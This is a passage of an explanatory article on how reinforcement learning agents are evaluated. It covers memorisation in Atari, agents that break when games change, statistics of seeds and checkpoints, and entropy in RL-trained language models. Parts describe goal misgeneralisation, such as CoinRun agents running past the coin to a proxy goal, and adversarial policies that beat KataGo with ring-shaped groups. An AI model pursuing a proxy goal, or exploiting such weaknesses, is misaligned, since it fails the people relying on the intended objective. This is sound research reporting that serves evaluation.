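The researchers trained the Brute and a deep Q-network for 50 million frames. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, which gave each step a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action.

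| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | Deep Q-network | Deep Q-network, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as the deep Q-network in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute did badly in every game tested, while the deep Q-network's scores barely changed. Sticky actions give each switch between actions a 75% chance of taking effect immediately. If a memorised sequence has 100 switches, the chance that they all do so is 0.75^100, or about one in three trillion.

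Both programs trained with sticky actions on, so the table shows that memorising no longer works under those conditions. It doesn't show how a trained policy copes with a sudden change. To examine that, Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone with an evolutionary algorithm. Agents that had memorised their moves did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Agents that had trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the randomised ones.

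Random starting positions are a weaker safeguard. If each episode begins with 0 to 30 idle frames, there are at most 31 starting positions, and the game is deterministic from each one. A program like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of actions for each.

Replacing some actions with uniformly random ones prevents memorisation, but it can ruin a good policy. In Qbert, a single wrong jump takes the player off the edge of a pyramid. Sticky actions instead sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. The agent can stop pressing the button before it reaches the edge, and the old action will probably not last long enough to carry it over. Sticky actions still tend to lower scores, according to *Dopamine*, but Rainbow stayed ahead of the ordinary deep Q-network.

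A deep Q-network that does well with sticky actions must be responding to the screen, but it may be responding to the wrong part of it.

### Watching the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The game moves the opponent's paddle to the height of the ball, with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore return the ball by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's.

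They noticed this because some of their agents, called SCoBots, use a decision tree that people can read step by step. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball was still visible, yet both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player. They had not revealed the weakness because they show which objects matter but not how the network uses them.

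When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs, the resulting agents could play with or without a visible opponent, so the ball alone is enough to play well. The first agents followed the opponent's paddle instead, which worked well in the training game. It is less certain why they did so, but the game draws the ball with a flicker, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

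In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested PPO agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the original game averaged 16.0 on it and −12.6 on the new version. Agents trained on the new version averaged 18.1 on it, so that version isn't harder to learn.

### Lower scores in easier games

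Agents and people both often do worse when a game gets harder, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests changes that should make games easier or leave their difficulty the same. It uses an expanded version of HackAtari, which alters a running game by overwriting values in its memory.

The study covers 17 games with about 30 variants. The agents include a deep Q-network, three of its successors (C51, i-DQN and MDQN) and two actor-critic agents (PPO and IMPALA). All had trained for 200 million frames with a sticky-action probability of 0.25. The researchers tested each agent for 30 episodes per variant, without further training.

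For comparison, the researchers tested 128 people on 15 of the games. Each person practiced a single game for 10 to 15 minutes and was then tested for 15 minutes on the original and 15 minutes on one variant. The researchers deliberately did not recruit professional players.

People did much better on the variant in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changes.

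The agents' scores mostly collapsed. The table gives typical scores on the original game and then on the variant.

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
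| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: player and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues first subtract what random play would score:

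change = [(variant score − random on variant) − (original score − random on original)] / |original score − random on original|

In Pong, random play scores about −20. PPO's lead over random play therefore shrinks from about 38 points to 5, a change of about −87 percent. A change of −100 percent means the agent does no better than random play.

IMPALA lost more than half its lead in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost even more. But IMPALA's average score across the variants was still above that of expert human players. This is possible because an agent that starts at three times the human level can lose half its score and still be well ahead. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's learning method makes it more robust. Its network also differs from that of most other agents, so the comparison can't show whether the learning method or the network is responsible.

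The SCoBots lost the least, about 20 percent overall. Like some other agents in the study, they receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. All of these object-based agents coped with changed colours, but most lost a lot when the rules or movements changed.

Robustness to one change did not reliably predict robustness to another, even within a single game. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When all the cars stopped on the road, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. When the cars stopped at the edge instead, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA scored 11.

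### Were the tests fair?

These agents trained on one game, and their reward depended on that game alone. It is therefore reasonable not to blame the learning algorithms when the agents fail to generalise. For the same reason, a high plateau in the original game reveals little about how they would perform in any other version.

The objection that some variants change what the agent has to do is harder to dismiss. *HackAtari* helps address it by also reporting how PPO performed after training directly on each variant for 10 million frames.

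| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variant | Trained and tested on variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

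In the first three games, the same algorithm could master the variant, so the low scores in the middle column reflect what the agents had learned from the original game. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, training on the variant didn't help.

The official aim of the Atari game Kangaroo is to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. In a variant without monkeys, they have to climb, which they never learned to do. Human players averaged 12,200 points in this variant, compared with 2,344 in the original. The variant is easier for someone who knows the aim, but it removes the rewards that an agent would find first.

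Colour changes may also be unfair because PPO received greyscale pictures, in which two colours that people easily tell apart can have nearly the same shade. A red boxer might therefore be much harder for the agent to pick out than for a person.

The human comparison was also uneven. Participants had 15 minutes to get used to the variant, while the agents could not learn during the test. By then, the participants had also practised for up to half an hour, and no control group spent the last 15 minutes on the original game. Practice may explain part of their improvement, though it can't explain why the agents got worse.

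Raw scores can also overstate how well a policy handles a changed task. One variant of Asterix raised IMPALA's score from about 3,500 to 240,000, probably because each item was worth more points. Subtracting a random policy's score doesn't correct for that. The study's overall averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, which limits the influence of such cases.

The general pattern also held in a newer test. For *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games lost reward under most changes, including simplifications and changes to the graphics alone. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes may alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommend reporting different kinds of change separately. That seems right, since averaging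 results from Pong and Kangaroo would combine two quite different failures.

### Running past the coin

The Pong agents failed because they could no longer play properly. An agent can also keep all its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples.

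One example is CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

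Success rates can conceal this behaviour. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of the test levels, but a simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often on its path. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

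Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimates across 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before it. Training had produced a policy of going right and a value estimate that favoured the wall, and neither relied on the coin.

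In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had determined whether the target was "yellow" or "a line".

The proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly during training. In a third task, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. Training had many chests and few keys. When the researchers made keys plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

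### Which kind of variety helps?

Training on many levels does make agents more general. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), who designed CoinRun, report in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that with enough training levels and time, their algorithms learn a nearly optimal policy for all of its levels. However, the coin is always at the far right of these levels. Armstrong and colleagues used 100,000 levels with varied obstacles, so their agent learned to handle obstacles. Since the coin's position never varied, the agent got no extra reward for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

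When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. An otherwise perfect agent that ignored the coin but hit it by chance in 55 percent of those levels would have an average return of 9.91 instead of 10. That difference would be hard to notice on a reward curve, yet it was enough to change what the agent learned. Training could have stopped at 9.91 by the reasoning of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but in practice it mostly went further.

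Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last 20 percent of the level. Their agent then went for the coin wherever it was. A similar change worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco's team placed the cheese randomly within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. There is no general rule for how much the goal's position must vary in training.

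The designer may also not know which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose training levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best policy. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible is also close to optimal on any mix of the available levels.

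In the grid-world tests, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy goal. Agents trained with current regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too. These methods also require a simulator that can produce levels that expose the proxy goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

When neither is available, a person may have to supply the missing information. In the CoinRun study by Armstrong and colleagues, a proprietary algorithm compared images from the new levels with those from training and produced two possible goals. A person picked the right one, and after training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. That single choice settled which goal was intended, which 200 million steps of training had left open. However, this is only one test, and the researchers' own company develops the algorithm.

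### Beating a superhuman Go program

An opponent can deliberately search for a policy's weak spots. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned largely by playing against itself. In self-play, both sides use nearly the same policy, so the average win rate stays around 50 percent however strong the program is.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. Its best-known attack uses ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges. The attack could still succeed when KataGo looked further ahead, examining up to 10 million positions per move. One author, an expert Go player, learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

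KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. From December 2022, about 0.08 percent of self-play games started from one of them, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained networks against new attackers. One attacker beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used a different trick, which leads KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly. This attack works less well than the ring attack when KataGo searches more deeply, but a human expert can copy it too.

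KataGo had learned from far more varied positions than an Atari agent, and its developers knew about the first weakness, but training it on examples of that weakness still left it open to another. A program's results against ordinary opponents are therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent that is looking for mistakes.

### What could more exploration fix?

Exploration can help if some sequence of actions in the training environment leads to a state where the right policy earns more reward than the wrong one. Otherwise, the agent won't find evidence against the wrong policy however long it explores, and someone has to change the environment.

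Exploration could help in Kangaroo. The baby kangaroo is also on the top floor in the original game, so an agent that explored further could learn to climb before anyone removed the monkeys. It might still punch instead of climbing, because punching earns more reward. Delfosse and colleagues got their SCoBots to complete the level by adding a reward based on the distance to the baby.

Exploration can help the drifting cart-pole agent too. Training episodes are capped at 500 steps, but random pushes can bring the cart close to the edge early in an episode. Drifting there soon ends the episode and reduces the total reward, so the agent can learn to steer back.

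Random actions can also discourage memorisation, as long as the agent has to score well while they occur. They disrupt the agent's usual sequence of actions, so it has to respond to what is on the screen.

In the cross-shaped grid of *Explore-Go*, the agent could reach the revealing situations just by wandering around. In CoinRun, the agent can't move the coin, so it could visit every corner of all 100,000 levels and still find the coin only at the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about any level where every ideal policy for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal, since such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy perfectly.

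Pong is closer to CoinRun because the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does. Random paddle movements therefore do little to separate the opponent's position from the ball's. Hiding the opponent in some training episodes would separate them completely, but that changes the game, which no setting of epsilon can do.

In Go, the positions that defeat KataGo are all legal, so self-play could in principle reach them, but they are hard to find among the enormous number of other positions. A few random moves are very unlikely to build a ring of stones that KataGo misjudges, whereas training an opponent to beat KataGo rewards the moves that build one.

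## How much can an average return hide?

A policy can also have a high average return and still fail in some episodes of the unchanged training task. An averaged curve doesn't show how often this happens because it leaves out the distribution of returns.

### Two agents that average 90

Suppose one agent scores 90 points in every episode, and another scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both have a mean return of 90, but if a score of 0 means a crashed drone, only the first agent is usable.

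A single episode distinguishes the two agents, because the erratic one never scores 90. A moving average over 100 episodes hides the individual scores. The steady agent's curve is a flat line at 90, while the erratic agent's usually stays between 84 and 96 and almost never drops below 80. Averaging over ten seeds as well narrows that range to about 88 to 92, which looks like ordinary training noise.

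Ten seeds can also average 90 if nine of the agents always score 100 and one always scores 0. The averaged curve is then flat at 90, a score that no agent ever gets. This case is much easier to deal with than the erratic agent, because discarding the bad seed is enough.

### How many clean test episodes are enough?

If an agent fails each test episode independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1 percent of episodes has a 74 percent chance of completing 30 without a failure.

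To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, a clean test has to be long enough that such an agent would pass it at most 5 percent of the time:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That takes 299 episodes without a failure. A test that tolerates a single failure needs 473.

| Test episodes, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
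| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 5 to 20 test episodes that Stable-Baselines3 recommends can give a rough estimate of the average return, but an agent that fails one time in seven could still complete 20 episodes without failing.

The calculation assumes that the policy stays fixed and that the episodes are independent, so it doesn't apply to training episodes or to repeats of a deterministic game from the same start. The result also holds only for the epsilon and environment version used in the test.

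### When one seed in twenty fails

The same arithmetic applies to training runs, which take far more compute than test episodes. Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed this early on in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained ten agents to run in HalfCheetah with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and changed only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two curves differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. Both groups used the same algorithm and settings, so anyone who presented the better group as a new method would have reported an improvement that didn't exist.

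The software mattered too. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points in HalfCheetah.

A typical experiment can miss rare bad seeds. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained deep Q-networks on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and found that about 5 percent of runs did very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of including none of these. For one such set of ten good runs, four of the intervals they calculated for the average were too optimistic and missed the true value.

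Patterson and colleagues found that about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average in this task. But 30 runs miss the failures entirely 21 percent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad seed.

Rare catastrophic runs occurred in nearly every environment tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and kept losing points until the time limit. In Cliff World, some stayed in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump straight off the cliff.

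A short time limit can make such failures look mild. In Mountain Car, an agent has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to get it up a hill, losing a point at every step. With a limit of 10,000 steps, a stuck agent can lose 10,000 points in an episode. Later versions of the task introduced a limit of 200 steps, so a stuck agent loses at most 200 points before a new episode begins. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for another algorithm and found that the shorter limits gave better averages and much less variation between runs.

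### Which summary shows the failures?

Most papers show a confidence interval around the mean. This interval measures how precisely the researchers know the average, not how much the agents differ, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows. To show how much the agents differ, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains, say, 90 percent of all agents the algorithm would produce. More runs make this estimate more accurate but don't shrink the range to zero.

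An average return can be typical of very few agents. In Mountain Car, 1,000 deep Q-network agents had a mean return of about −425, but the most common return was about −450, and some agents reached −250.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps of training, or two to three hours of play. Most papers had used three or five runs per game. The team trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see how much a published result could vary by chance. They found that the usual summary, the median score across games, would need roughly 50 to 100 runs per game to reduce its uncertainty to an acceptable level.

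They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the pooled runs from all games after dropping the best and worst quarters. To get a confidence interval, they repeat two steps thousands of times: draw a new set of runs from the existing ones within each game, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the mean. The interval contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The interquartile mean works well across many games, where a few very easy or nearly impossible ones can distort the average. Patterson and colleagues object that, within a single task, it discards the runs that failed. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* uses it for one network setting at a time because it is less sensitive to unusual seeds. But a base station that fails on one seed in ten would then look fine. Agarwal and colleagues also advise plotting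 the whole distribution of scores, which keeps the failed runs visible.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures for spread and for bad outcomes. For spread, it uses the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For bad outcomes, it uses the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst few percent of results. Researchers can apply both to changes over time within a run, differences between runs, and repeated episodes of one fixed policy.

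| Summary of the returns | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Median | 90 | 100 |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 100 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 90 | 0 |

Only the last row reveals the erratic agent's failures. The median and the interquartile mean even make it look better than the steady agent.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 seeds per task, and ran each final policy 30 times. Soft actor-critic and TD3, another actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, had the best median performance during training, but their final policies did relatively poorly on spread and worst-case return. Thirty runs are few for measuring worst-case return, since the worst 5 percent would be only one or two of them. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the same measures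 for agents that defend computer networks.

### One update away from a fall

Failures can also appear and disappear between successive versions of one network. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single learning update can change the return. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with TD3, soft actor-critic and PPO. They made 1,000 new versions of each policy by applying one update, using a different batch of data each time, and ran every version for 1,000 steps. Nothing in the simulated robots, the policies or the starting position was random, so any difference in return came from the update.

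Policies with the same average return across their 1,000 updated versions could have very different distributions of return. For some policies, nearly every update left the return about the same, while for others, up to roughly 10 percent of the updates cut it to less than half its most common value.

In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has to walk, the failing versions usually earned reward at the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep made the robot fall. In HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode, the failing versions got stuck and only sometimes recovered.

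This makes the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of the network, a risky choice. If 10 percent of updates lead to a fall, one more training step would have had a one in ten chance of producing a much worse policy. The training curve may contain brief dips that point to the problem, but smoothing tends to remove them. Extra test episodes from the same starting position wouldn't reveal the problem either. Rahn and colleagues therefore advise against simply deploying the last policy.

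It is less clear how much this fragility matters after training, when the network's weights no longer change. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with stable neighbours may also cope better with other disturbances, such as the differences between a simulation and a real robot. This is plausible because the fragile policies they examined had visibly less stable gaits, but their main experiments changed only the network's weights.

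A more stable policy is often close by in weight space. When the researchers moved the weights in a straight line between two policies from the same run, the return rarely collapsed along the way, even if one policy was fragile and the other stable. It collapsed far more often between policies from different runs.

Another method filters TD3's updates. After each update, it estimates the average return of the worst policies that one more update could produce, and it undoes the update if this estimate has dropped too far. After only 40 updates, the risk of a severe drop had fallen more than with ordinary TD3. The method needs many extra episodes for every update, so it is practical mainly in a fast simulator.

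The training algorithm may also matter. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) takes policies that already solve a task and measures how much their weights can change before the policies fail. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by testing randomly altered copies of it, typically withstood changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained with PPO did, depending on the definition of failure.

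### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

If the last checkpoint may be a bad one, it makes sense to test several and keep the best, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it.

Suppose a researcher saves ten copies of the erratic agent, all equally good, and tests each for 10 episodes. Each copy has a 35 percent chance of a perfect score (0.9^10), so there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one scores 100. A researcher who picks the best copy and reports its score would usually report 100 for an agent that averages 90. Testing the chosen copy again on new episodes would remove the bias.

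Agarwal and colleagues found this effect in published results. The results for an algorithm called CURL used the highest of ten evaluations during training. CURL's baseline was an older algorithm, DER. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

Picking the best seed has the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training ten agents and keeping the best, as a company might, is itself an algorithm, so the best score from ten seeds is the result of a single run of it. Measuring the algorithm's performance means repeating the whole procedure several times.

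Researchers need to take similar care when choosing settings such as the learning rate or the exploration schedule, because the best score rises as they try more settings, even if all the settings are equally good. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the setting with one set of seeds and measuring its performance with new ones. This gives a fair estimate for the chosen setting, though another setting may be better.

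New episodes are enough to retest one saved policy, as in Wang and Ueda's second round of 400 test episodes, but retesting a claim about the algorithm requires training runs with new seeds.

### Rankings that change with the amount of training

Comparisons also depend on when training stops. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compares deep Q-learning algorithms on Atari games after 100,000 steps and in runs of up to 200 million frames. C51 and IQN, which learn a whole distribution of returns for each action, belong to a family that does well with long training. With short training, the dueling network had the highest median. It is a simpler design from 2016 that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.

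The table shows some of the results after 100,000 steps, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. The dueling network clearly leads on the median and the 20th percentile, but Double DQN and C51 have higher means.

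Korkmaz argues that researchers chose the wrong baselines because they assumed that the best algorithms for long training would also be best for short training. The original DrQ paper, for example, reported an 82 percent improvement over DER, although DrQ builds on the dueling network. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over the plain dueling network at 11 percent. Korkmaz also argues that the selection of games for Atari 100k was biased towards those where either Rainbow or the benchmark designers' own algorithm did well.

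The paper's theory explains how a ranking can reverse. For a certain class of tasks and linear learners, the reward lost over K episodes, compared with perfect play, grows roughly as

loss ≈ d · √K + √d · I · K

Here d is the number of features in the model, and I is the error that remains because the model can't represent the values exactly. Suppose a small model has 10 features and an error of 0.05, and a large one has 100 features and an error of 0.001. After 100 episodes, the formula gives a loss of about 116 for the small model and 1,001 for the large one. After a million episodes, the losses are about 168,000 and 110,000, so the large model has the lower loss.

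An agent whose curve has gone flat can therefore be ahead of one that will later overtake it. But Korkmaz goes too far in concluding that performance with long training carries no relevant information about performance with short training, because the theorem proves only that rankings can reverse in specially constructed tasks.

### A minimum report

Anyone who wants to judge a trained agent by its returns needs at least the following:

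- The number of seeds, including those that failed, with a separate curve for each run. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few.
- The number of test episodes for each fixed policy, the time limit, and how the researchers chose the checkpoint. If they picked the best of several, the score should come from a new test.
- The value of epsilon during the test, and preferably results at several values. DrQ's original code used 0.05, while the usual value for Atari is 0.001, so Agarwal and colleagues also ran a version with the standard settings.
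- The distribution of returns, shown separately across episodes and across seeds, because an unreliable policy and an unreliable training process need different remedies.
- The lower tail, meaning the number of failures, the average of the worst 5 percent of episodes, and the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out.

Over 300 test episodes, the erratic agent would typically have a mean return of about 90, a median of 100, about 30 failures, and an average of 0 across its worst 5 percent of episodes.

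## Does the same caution apply when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

When language models learn to solve maths and coding problems by reinforcement learning, their reward also tends to climb and then go flat. They have no epsilon, but their exploration usually still fades during training.

### Exploring by sampling

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. The model explores by sampling from these probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem can differ.

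In the usual set-up, a checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all eight attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 92 percent of the time when the success rate is either 1 percent or 99 percent.

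A deep Q-network normally starts with random weights, but a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so some of its first attempts are usually right. How much the model explores also changes with every update to its token probabilities instead of following a set schedule, much as robot agents trained with PPO learn their own σ.

The checker can also reward things other than reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting and reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

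The usual measure of how much a language model still explores is entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and researchers average H over the tokens in the model's attempts. For two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.33 if their probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, and 0.06 if they are 99 and 1 percent.

### Reward rises as entropy falls

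In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. The last two thirds of training added less than 7 percent of the accuracy gain.

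They found that a simple formula links accuracy on test problems, R, to entropy:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but three different training algorithms gave the same curve. The formula predicts that accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, for example, accuracy rises from 24 to 38 percent as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and only to 40 percent as entropy falls the rest of the way to zero.

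For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. They say the formula is not universal, since studies that used other starting models or data not generated by the current policy found different patterns.

Their theory also explains why entropy falls. Rewarding a likely choice makes the policy more certain, while rewarding an unlikely one makes it less certain. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, increasing the first to 95 percent lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, but increasing the second to 20 percent raises it to 0.50. A pretrained model's likely choices tend to be its better ones, so training mostly reinforces those.

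### Does lost entropy cause the plateau?

The fit can't show whether entropy and accuracy are causally linked. If entropy and the remaining distance to the best accuracy both halved every 100 steps for unrelated reasons, plotting one against the other would still give a perfectly straight line. The early predictions help save computing time, but they too require only that the two quantities keep moving together.

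Changing entropy directly is a better test, and the results are mixed. Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the training objective. Small bonuses had almost no effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy.

A more selective method worked better. It restrains updates only for the 0.2 percent of tokens (0.02 percent for the largest model) that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model. These gains support the idea that lost entropy holds models back, although the method also changes what the model learns from each attempt.

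However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* reports that training a model to be more certain of its outputs, without giving it any correct answers, substantially improved its results in maths, physics and coding. Some of the reward gained in ordinary training may therefore come from the loss of entropy itself.

Entropy can also change when the rewards give the model nothing to learn. Like PPO, GRPO limits how much a round of updates can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it even if the rewards are random. Loosening the upper limit is a common way to keep entropy from collapsing, but *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that performance still stalled later.

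*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) compared several training methods and found no consistent link between entropy and final accuracy. With one method, entropy fell close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained with one of the entropy-preserving methods proposed by Cui and colleagues, fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format.

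Very low entropy is likely to slow learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that entropy limits the size of the updates, and a model that gives the same answer eight times gets no signal from GRPO. But average entropy across all problems is a crude measure. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a model benefits from becoming more certain on easy problems but needs to keep its answers varied on problems it can only just solve.

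### One attempt or 256?

A rising reward can mean that the model has found new solutions or that it produces known ones more often. To separate the two, researchers compare success in one attempt with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

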